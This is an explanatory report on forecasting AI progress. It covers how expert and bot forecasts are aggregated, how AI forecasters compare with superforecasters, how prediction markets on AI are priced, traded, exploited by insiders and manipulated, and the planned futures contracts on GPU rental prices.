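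A track record is also a weaker guide to AI in 2040 than to next month's news. Nobody has a record of accurate fifteen-year forecasts about AI, so the weights have to come from how well people have forecast other questions.

Another way to favour good forecasters is to pay them. Metaculus runs tournaments with cash prizes and divides each prize pool according to how accurate people were and how much they forecast. Sharing the pool makes it less tempting to gamble on extreme answers than a single prize for the winner would. The company also pays Pro Forecasters, most of them recruited from users with the best records, to answer questions for clients and explain their reasoning.

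### What one number hides

Two panels can have the same median for very different reasons. On one, everybody may be unsure. On the other, everybody may be confident but disagree. A statistical identity separates the two:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's expected values

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose three experts forecast a benchmark score of 20, 30 and 40 points respectively, each with a standard deviation of 8 points around their own forecast, and so a variance of 64. The variance between the three forecasts is 66.7. Adding the two gives a total variance of 130.7, of which 49% is uncertainty within individuals and 51% is disagreement between them.

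The variation in LEAP experts' forecasts split in the same proportions. Across the questions in the first three surveys that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. For the public, the figures were 37% and 63%. Members of the public may have been too sure of their own answers, or their answers may simply have been more scattered, perhaps because some people misunderstood the questions.

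The same calculation produces a pooled distribution, which combines each expert's whole forecast instead of just their best guess. It is the distribution that results from picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome according to that expert's probabilities. AI Impacts does something similar when it averages its respondents' curves.

A pooled distribution is usually wider than a typical individual's. For the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's middle 50% ran from 9% to 28%, while the pooled range was 7% to 35%. For the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030, the typical expert's range was 8% to 35% and the pooled range was 7% to 46%. Planners should generally use the pooled range, because the typical expert's range leaves out the chance that this expert is wrong and a colleague is right.

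Adding experts won't narrow the pooled range if the new ones disagree as much as the existing ones. Discussion might narrow it if the disagreement comes from facts that only some of them know. Most of the uncertainty that individual experts express in their own forecasts will remain until events resolve it.

Experts can disagree even more sharply on yes-or-no questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. Many of them were therefore far from the mild optimism that the median alone would suggest.

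### AI systems as forecasters

The forecasts being combined no longer have to come from people. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that lets it search the news and check its work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws together 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners in the platform's autumn 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts for each question.

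Many builders then correct the result with Platt scaling, which is close to the extremising formula. It replaces the log-odds L with a + dL, and fits a and d to past questions. If d is below 1, the correction pulls forecasts towards 50% instead of away from it. On Metaculus, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016.

The main test of such systems against superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a computer generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adjusts for question difficulty. Epoch AI notes that an uninformed guess gets 50.

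By July 2026, several AI systems had become about as accurate as the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgement than the database questions do.

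Finding no difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, especially in a small sample. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with people who answered different questions two years earlier. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and experiments have found that teams do better.

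Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and superforecasters beat it. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters were at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, barely worse than a perfect 0. A forecaster who says 100% also risks an infinite log loss if the event doesn't happen.

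The comparison may be unfair to the AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the paper compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

Metaculus has tested bots against active human forecasters. In four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of Pro Forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time, though one of the four results could easily have been luck. In the last quarter, the bots trailed by 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, this means the Pros gave the eventual outcome roughly 1.22 times the probability the bots did. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its ordinary users by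 April and the Pros by mid-2027. By May, bots were close to the ordinary users but still behind the Pros.

The specialised systems then improved faster than that. On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

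A high ranking in the Cup can overstate a bot's skill, because bots keep forecasting more persistently than most people. In summer 2025 one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551, in the top 7%. Among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 37th, which is below average. Persistence alone can't explain first place, though, since the winner also had to beat the most persistent humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict tests.

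Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters at short-range questions. That is sooner than most people expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI systems haven't yet clearly beaten the superforecasters, and one respondent warned that with so many systems entering, one could eventually pass the superforecasters' score by luck.

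Nobody has shown that the skill carries over to long-range questions, or to conditional ones, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### When the models make the same mistakes

Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel out. If AI systems learned from similar data and read the same news, their errors may not. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error variance of their average, as a share of one forecaster's, is

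ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging ten forecasters removes 72% of the error variance if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, but only 18% if ρ is 0.8. At 0.8, averaging a thousand removes only 20%, so a thousand similar bots may forecast little better than two or three.

One likely source of similarity is the current market price, which ForecastBench shows entrants for each market question. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had correlations above 0.95 with the market. One anonymous entrant's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time.

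Copying a good market price is a sensible way to get a good score. Dominus calculated that submitting the price would earn 70.9 points. ForecastBench's test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market, and they still scored slightly lower than the price alone. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, and Cassi's system came closest to significantly beating it, with 75.6 and 76.6 points.

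A crowd of such systems would mostly count the same market repeatedly. Extremising their average would be a mistake, because it treats repeated information as new. Some builders try to combine models that make different errors. The company Mantic designed an experimental group of four models from different developers. It included Grok 4 and a specially trained open model partly because they tend to make different mistakes from the others.

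Forecasts of AI progress may be especially vulnerable to shared errors. Every language model's training data stops at some date, and its forecasts get worse as that data ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which searching the news reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Models that finished training at about the same time could have similarly outdated information about what AI can do, and so all underestimate progress.

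Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, but AI still influences it through human forecasters. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If a hundred of them ask the same chatbot about the same question, Metaculus still counts a hundred separate forecasts.

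## Prediction markets on AI: prices, thin trading and insiders

Traders in a prediction market decide how much their own opinions count by choosing how much money to risk, whereas in a survey that decision falls to whoever combines the answers. Someone who knows a lot about the next OpenAI model can bet heavily, and someone who is only guessing can stay out. In theory, the price should therefore reflect more knowledge than a simple average of opinions. But most of the money bet on AI goes to narrow questions about the next few weeks, and contracts on larger questions attract very little.

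### How a price forms

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, depending on whether a stated event happens. Exchanges sell a "Yes" version, which pays if the event happens, and a "No" version, which pays if it doesn't. One of each always pays $1 in total, so the two prices should add up to about $1.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, traders post offers in an order book, a public list of the prices at which people will buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 57 cents and the best offer to sell it is 61 cents. The 4-cent difference is the bid-ask spread, which a trader loses by buying and then immediately selling. Analysts usually read the midpoint, 59 cents, as a probability of 59%. The last trade is a worse guide because it may have happened hours earlier, at a price nobody now offers.

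A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance should value Yes at 70 cents. If she buys at 61 cents, she expects to make 9 cents a contract. Her purchases use up the cheapest offers and raise the price, until she runs out of money or the price reaches 70 cents. Traders who think the event is less likely lower the price by selling Yes or buying No. The price stops moving when nobody wants to trade at the prices on offer.

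### Why a price is only roughly a probability

Fees leave a small gap between the price and what traders believe. Kalshi's standard fee has long been 7% of p(1 − p) per contract, where p is the price, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 51% would expect to lose money by buying at 50 cents, so she doesn't trade and the price doesn't reflect her view. Fees on Polymarket's AI contracts have been much lower. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page of data from June 2026 on one such contract, lists $71 in fees on $78,000 of trading.

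Hedging can cause a larger error. A translator who fears that AI will take her work might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, even though she puts the chance at 20%. She expects to lose money on the contract, as most people do on fire insurance, but it pays when she needs the money most. If many buyers think like her and sellers dislike risk, the price will be higher than anyone's estimate of the probability. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* mentions this bias, but also says that firms have so far shown little demand for hedging against AI's effects on jobs. The bias is probably small now, but would grow if these markets became useful as insurance.

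Wealth matters too, because a rich trader can move the price further than a poor one. Suppose every trader bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, a strategy called Kelly betting. At a price of π, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is p will buy this many Yes contracts (a negative number means buying No):

w(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

Every Yes needs a matching No, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. The bottom of the fraction is the same for everyone, which leaves

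π = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The price is then the average belief, weighted by wealth. If nine traders with $1,000 each believe the probability is 60% and a tenth trader with $21,000 believes it is 20%, the price is 32 cents, although the median belief is 60% and the mean is 56%. This weighting is sensible if the tenth trader got rich by forecasting well, but not if she got rich from cryptocurrency and knows nothing about AI.

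### The AI contracts on offer

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses play money. The largest regular AI contracts are on which company or model will be first on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives their prices and volumes. Struct's *Chatgpt Markets* page gives the AGI contract's price in April 2026. The Manifold example is *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, as it stood in May 2025.

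| Exchange | Money | Question | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real | Which company will have the best AI model at the end of November 2026? | Google 97%, Anthropic 1% (24 November) | About $1.95 million, including the Kalshi contracts below |
| Kalshi | Real | Which model will be top on 30 November 2026? | A separate price for each listed model | Included above; $97,000 for October's contracts |
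| Polymarket | Real | Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027? | 16% (April) | $78,000 (June) |
| Manifold | Play | Which company's AI will be best at the end of 2025? | Google 47%, OpenAI 24% (May 2025) | 22,000 units of play money |

Manifold's traders had the right favourite, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished 2025 in first place. In the spring of 2026, traders could also bet real money on whether an OpenAI model would score at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and on whether investors would value Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. Struct lists less than $1,000 of trading on each contract, but doesn't give the period covered.

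The monthly leaderboard contracts are much bigger. From August 2025 to October 2026, they drew about $202 million in trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Trading on Polymarket peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. These totals exaggerate the money at stake, because the same dollar counts again each time it changes hands. DeFi Rate also counts each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1, even if the buyer paid 5 cents.

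Asterisk (2026) gives a far lower total of $25 million for AI markets on the two exchanges up to March 2026. Polymarket's December contract alone exceeded that. The two counts probably cover different contracts, because Asterisk's author first removed whole categories of markets that he considered useless.

Polymarket's traders bet on a company, while Kalshi's bet on a named model. Kalshi may not list every model that could win, and in July, September and October 2026, every model it listed lost. Adding up the prices of Anthropic's listed models therefore doesn't give the probability that Anthropic will be first.

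A writer in Asterisk doubts that anyone choosing an AI supplier or writing a regulation could learn much from these markets, and he is probably right. A leaderboard contract forecasts how the companies will rank, which may have little to do with how fast AI is progressing. Google's price could be 97 cents whether every company made a breakthrough that month or none did.

The AGI contract pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, and OpenAI decides what to announce. At the end of 2025, The Information found prices of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket for such an announcement during 2026. At about the same time, Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The two forecasts don't conflict, because Manifold's is about the technology rather than a company's announcement of it.

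### A market that never lacks a counterparty

An order book is useless when nobody turns up to trade. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a way round this called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor pays for a computer program that will always buy or sell, at a price that depends on how many contracts traders already hold. If they hold q₁ Yes contracts and q₂ No contracts, the program calculates

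C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next Yes contract is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which controls how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose b is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet. The price starts at 50 cents and C is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. A trader who wants to move the price to 80 cents has to buy 1,386 Yes contracts, which raises C to 1,000 × ln 5, or $1,609. She pays the difference, about $916, which is an average of 66 cents a contract.

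If the event happens, she collects $1,386 and makes a profit of $470. If it doesn't, she loses her $916. If she really believes 80%, her expected profit is

(0.8 × $470) − (0.2 × $916) ≈ $193

A trader who thinks a contract is worth 80 cents maximizes her expected profit by buying until the price reaches 80 cents. Stopping earlier would reduce that profit, and so would buying more, because each further contract costs more than she thinks it is worth.

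The market rewards honest forecasts in the same way as the logarithmic score. A 50% forecast of an event that happens has a log loss of 0.69, and an 80% forecast has a log loss of 0.22. The difference of 0.47, multiplied by $1,000, is her profit of $470. In effect, each trader earns or loses money according to how much they improve or worsen the log loss of the price.

The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price almost to 100% and the event happens, or almost to 0% and it doesn't. At b = $1,000, that loss is b ln 2, or $693, however many people trade. With ten possible outcomes, such as ten companies that might have the best model, the maximum loss is b ln 10, or $2,303. A larger b makes the price steadier but increases the sponsor's possible loss. At b = $10, anyone could move the price from 50% to 80% for about $9.

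Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so trading in their thinner markets depends on people posting offers. Manifold has an automated counterparty, though it uses a different formula from Hanson's.

### Why ten-year questions barely trade

AGI forecasters often want probabilities for 2030 or 2036. But traders must pay for their contracts upfront, and a stake that earns no interest for ten years is expensive even if the bet is good.

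Suppose a trader believes an event has a 60% chance of happening within ten years, and wants a return of at least 4% a year, which compounds to 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48 times her money. She will pay at most 0.60 / 1.48, or 41 cents, for a Yes contract, and at most 0.40 / 1.48, or 27 cents, for a No contract. She will therefore buy No only if Yes is priced at 73 cents or more, and she won't trade when the price of Yes is between 41 and 73 cents.

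| Time until the contract ends | She buys Yes below | She buys No when Yes is above | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58 cents | 62 cents | 4 cents |
| 2 years | 55 cents | 63 cents | 8 cents |
| 5 years | 49 cents | 67 cents | 18 cents |
| 10 years | 41 cents | 73 cents | 32 cents |

A trade needs a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No, and both want to earn 4% a year. On a ten-year contract, each must think their side's probability is at least 1.48 times the price they pay. The two prices add up to $1, so the two probabilities must add up to at least 148%, which means the traders must disagree by at least 48 percentage points. On a one-year contract, a disagreement of 4 points is enough.

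The interest traders give up by tying money up in a bet can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Suppose everybody knows that something won't happen within five years, but Yes trades at 15 cents. Buying No costs 85 cents and returns $1 after five years, which is about 3.3% a year. Anyone who can earn 4% elsewhere won't buy No to correct the price. A 15-cent price on AGI by 2031 could therefore mean that traders give it a 15% chance, or that they think it's less likely but can earn more elsewhere than by betting against it.

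Traders can sell before the end date, which helps a little, but they need to find a buyer, who then faces the same problem for the remaining years.

Exchanges can close the gap by paying interest on the stake. Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions in 2024, initially at roughly 4% a year. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding certain long-running contracts, mostly political. Exchanges can change these rates, so a trader holding a ten-year contract can't rely on them. Interest doesn't help on Manifold, where a trader who ties up play money until 2036 can't use it on next week's questions.

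Markets on AI have a problem of their own that paying interest wouldn't solve. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, an online discussion post, asks how such markets can work if traders think advanced AI might kill them or lead to the seizure of their property. The traders who expect the most dramatic changes would have the least reason to bet on them. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036, but thinks money would be worthless to her in a third of those futures. She has only a 40% chance of winning money she can use, so she would pay at most 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then, even if the exchange paid full interest.

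### Paying for better markets

Empiricrafting, a newsletter on economics, proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists pay to create the missing markets. Most of its suggested contracts would forecast employment and earnings in a given occupation one, two or five years ahead. Students choosing a degree and governments deciding whom to retrain could use these forecasts. Other contracts would forecast AI capabilities directly, such as scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. If traders expected rapid gains in capability but little change in employment, the difference would show how slowly they expected AI to spread through the economy.

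The post argues that such markets don't exist because each potential trader is waiting for others. In a thin market the spread is wide, and large orders move the price against the person placing them, so informed people stay away and the market stays thin. A sponsor could get trading started by offering to both buy and sell, but would risk losing money to better-informed traders. Empiricrafting prefers that the sponsor pay other people to post competitive offers. Polymarket already allows this kind of sponsorship. The post compares it with the Forecasting Research Institute's paid surveys, in which the economists had almost nothing to lose by being wrong.

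Empiricrafting sets four tests for a good contract:

- **Verifiability.** Anyone must be able to check the outcome. Whether AI "caused" a company's sales to double fails, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.
- **Stability.** Somebody must keep publishing the same figure, measured in the same way, until the contract ends.
- **Robustness to gaming.** The quantity must be too large for a trader to move. A rich trader might distort the sales of one product, but not national employment in a large occupation.
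- **Attention.** People must care enough to trade. The post admits that unemployment contracts have failed this test so far.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes annual employment and wage figures for about 830 occupations. Contracts based on these figures would do well on the first three tests, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of AI. If the number of bookkeepers falls, a recession or a change in tax law may be responsible.

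The capability contracts do worse. ARC-AGI-3 looked like a good long-term measure in early 2026, when the best score was below 1%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had saturated it under one of two software setups. A contract with a 70% threshold would have paid out under that setup but not the other, and traders in a five-year contract would have had nothing left to forecast.

A Metaculus employee replied to the post that real incentives for labour forecasts already exist. Metaculus runs a tournament on automation and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and also pays a team of Pro Forecasters to take part. This weakens the post's claim that existing contests on these questions offer little reward. Entrants competing for a prize pool also don't have to put up a stake, so they don't forgo interest on that money.

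The other commenter, writing from a trader's point of view, warned that a few large sponsors with similar opinions could produce a busy market with a narrow spread and no new information. That depends on who trades. Under Empiricrafting's scheme, the sponsor pays for offers but doesn't choose the price, so the danger is that the few firms collecting the payments all use similar models, much like the AI forecasters that copy one another's errors.

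Nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough, as Empiricrafting acknowledges. The evidence on whether more trading improves accuracy is mixed. Asterisk looked at thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate. Among shorter markets, there was no clear relationship. This is mildly encouraging for sponsors, who would be funding long-running markets. But the comparison was not an experiment, so heavily traded questions may differ from neglected ones in other ways. Asterisk's author also runs a company that offers AI forecasts, a possible substitute for these markets.

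Kalshi's early experience shows that a market on an important subject can fail. In 2021 it offered weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, the kind economists had recommended, but they averaged $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price of one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, which they did. According to Asterisk, no hospital system or government agency seems to have adopted the forecasts.

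### Bets by people who already know

A staff member at an AI company may know a model's release date weeks before the public does. In early 2026, OpenAI told its employees that it had dismissed a colleague for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the person or identify the trades. The same report describes 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, The Information reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The timing of these bets is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the account owners worked for OpenAI or knew anyone who did.

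US prosecutors have charged one employee of a leading AI company, though his alleged bets were not about AI models. In May 2026 they accused a Google software engineer of using an internal tool to look up the company's most-searched people of 2025 before Google published the list. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

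The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates prediction markets, sued the engineer on the same day. It wants him to give up the profits, pay penalties and accept a trading ban, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*. He lives in Switzerland and traded on a market outside the United States, so National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* presents the case as a test of how far the agency's powers reach.

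US law allows some bets that use private information. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule generally applies only if a trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An OpenAI engineer who bets on a confidential release date probably breaks the rule, but an outsider who works out the date from public clues doesn't, because she has no duty to OpenAI.

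Levin and colleagues also distinguish knowing an outcome from being able to influence it. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contracts pay out if a company releases a given model by a given date, and their terms make that company the official source for the result. A manager there who had bet heavily against a release by Friday could therefore win by delaying it to fix one more bug.

Employers and exchanges have begun to respond to insider trading. OpenAI banned bets based on confidential information, but Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other organisations and found few with explicit rules on prediction markets. Exchanges had previously courted people with inside knowledge, arguing that their bets made prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket has since published rules against three kinds of insider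 trading, yyctrader reports in *Polymarket Tightens Insider Trading Rules*. The CFTC has issued guidance on how exchanges should prevent insider trading, according to CBS News.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that insiders are easy to catch because everyone can see the trades. In The Block's *You're committing crime in broad daylight* (2026), he says about 100 people complained within minutes when George Santos, a former congressman, traded on his own attendance at a speech. Kalshi also caught a teleprompter operator who had bet on the words President Trump would use. techAU's *Kalshi detected a teleprompter technician betting on Trump’s speeches* reports that the operator won 39 of his 49 trades and had to pay back $107,539 in profits plus a $65,000 penalty. Both men left obvious trails, but a patient insider who makes a few modest bets and loses some on purpose would be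 much harder to spot. The cases that exchanges announce therefore can't show how many insiders they miss.

Insider trading makes prices more accurate, at least for a while. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that the public and policymakers could therefore learn from market prices what is happening inside AI companies. If researchers at a company knew that its unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack, their bets might raise the price of a contract on AI-enabled attacks before anyone published the result. The post acknowledges that such bets could also leak dangerous information, and that people might change how they work if they expected leaks.

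Other traders pay for the insiders' information. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, 10% of traders already know the outcome, and the rest buy Yes or No at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be for Yes (the insiders' 10% plus half of the other 90%). If it isn't, 45% will be. A dealer who receives an order for Yes should raise her estimate to 55%, and must charge 55 cents to break even. Similarly, she can pay only 45 cents when someone sells. The other traders bear the cost of this 10-cent spread. If 30% of traders were insiders, the spread would be 30 cents, and most of the others would probably leave.

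An insider can make thousands of dollars betting on an AI product launch, but the public gains little from learning the date two days early. Early information about a dangerous capability would be much more valuable to the public, but an insider could make little money from it because few people trade such contracts. The OpenAI AGI contract, for example, had 504 traders and $9,139 of liquidity (roughly, the money available to trade against) when Struct recorded it. Someone who wanted to warn the public would do better to tell a regulator or a journalist. An internal market, like the one Google runs for its staff, would let employees bet without leaking secrets, but outsiders would learn nothing from it unless the company published the prices.

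### Pushing the price on purpose

A manipulator doesn't mind losing money on the bet, because she wants other people to believe the price. An AI company might want investors to think its model will win, and a campaigner might want AGI to look imminent.

Suppose a market uses Hanson's formula with b = $1,000, the true probability is 50%, and a manipulator pushes the price from 50 to 80 cents. She has an even chance of gaining $470 or losing $916, so she expects to lose $223. A trader who knows the true probability and moves the price back to 50 cents expects to gain the same $223. The manipulation therefore creates a reward for correcting the price, and a market with alert traders should recover quickly.

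Several experiments support this argument. Colin Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them just before the race, but on average the odds hardly moved. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made planned trades in an American election market in 2000, which distorted prices only briefly. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, paid some traders in a laboratory to raise the price. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as before.

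Later experiments were less reassuring about manipulation. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter gave manipulators plenty of money and no reason to care about trading profits. The manipulators were able to make the price uninformative and mislead people who relied on it. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and tracked the prices afterwards. The effects faded over time but were still visible 60 days later.

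The Manifold result is probably the best guide to the smaller AI contracts, even though its traders used play money. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price. The monthly leaderboard contracts have plenty of traders and a public ranking. The AGI contract has few traders, and other forecasts of AGI use different definitions, so a trader who sees its price jump can't easily tell whether somebody is manipulating it or has real information. The contract has about $9,000 of liquidity, so a few thousand dollars could probably move the price a long way. If a government treated the price as a warning, someone could create alarm cheaply.

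## Compute futures and asset prices as indirect signals

Few people bet on AI progress itself, but traders in much larger markets have to think about it. The rental price of an AI chip, the share price of the company that designs it and the interest rate on a 30-year government bond all depend partly on what AI will be able to do. A forecaster can try to infer what traders expect from these prices, but many other things affect them too.

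Compute futures, exchange-traded contracts on the future rental price of AI chips, would provide the closest link to AI. CME Group, the largest American operator of futures exchanges, hoped to open a market in them on 5 October 2026. The market didn't open, and nobody had traded a contract by mid-November.

### One chip for one month

CME's contracts would follow the hourly rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Both are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* sets the size of a contract at 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running day and night for an average month. The value of a contract is therefore

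730 × hourly rent

At $2.50 an hour, a contract is worth $1,825, and a one-cent change in the hourly rent changes its value by $7.30. The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers any computing time. If the final rent is above the price the two sides agreed on, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and if it is below, the buyer pays the seller.

Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s next March and buys 1,000 March contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the rent is $3.10, the company collects 60 cents × 730 hours, or $438, on each contract. That comes to $438,000, which exactly covers the increase in its rent. If the rent falls to $2.10, the company loses $292,000 on the contracts but saves the same amount on rent. A company that owns chips, or a bank that has lent money against them, could sell futures to protect itself against falling rents.

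CME plans a separate contract for each of the next 36 months. The 36 prices would form a futures curve, which is what interests forecasters. Futures traders put down a deposit rather than the full value, so a three-year contract ties up less money than a three-year event contract on a prediction market. But the curve would end after three years, well before the dates in most AGI forecasts.

### Waiting for the regulator

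In August, CME set the October launch date, subject to approval by the CFTC, which also regulates prediction markets. On 21 September the agency extended its review by 45 days because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, so trading can't start before early 2027. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) adds that CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange may list a similar contract during those 60 days.

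CME may face competition. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has announced two sets of compute futures (Kutler, 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). One would use a price index from Ornn, which runs a marketplace for GPUs. The other would use an index from NATIVX that combines the energy-adjusted price of computing with the price of network connections. A third company, Architect Financial Technologies, has bought a regulated exchange and plans futures and options on several makes of chip.

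Kalshi already lets people trade on chip rents, and in July it began publishing price curves based on those markets for the B200 and two other Nvidia chips. For now, these curves are among the few public forecasts of chip rents that come from people risking money. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has questioned why CME's contract needs a long review when Kalshi offers something similar, though he has a commercial interest in the answer.

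### There is no single price for an H100

The quality of a cash-settled contract is limited by the quality of the index used to settle it. CME chose indexes from Silicon Data, a start-up that tracks the hourly prices "neoclouds" charge for GPUs. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike hyperscalers, the giant general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Silicon Data also takes data from its sister company, Compute Exchange, where customers buy and sell computing time.

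Two identical H100s can rent for different amounts. One may stand alone while the other belongs to a cluster of thousands with fast connections between them, which a company needs to train a large model. Rents also vary with the region, the provider's reliability and the length of the contract. A price index has to combine these different rents into one number.

A simple average of rental prices can change even when every price stays the same. Suppose standalone H100s rent for $2.00 an hour and clustered ones for $3.00. If 80% of the rentals in the data are standalone, the average is $2.20. If that share falls to 50%, the average rises to $2.50, and the buyer of a futures contract on the average makes $219. An index maker can prevent this by fixing the share of each type, or by estimating how much each feature adds to the rent and subtracting it. Both methods need plenty of data on each type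 of rental and must be updated as customers' habits change.

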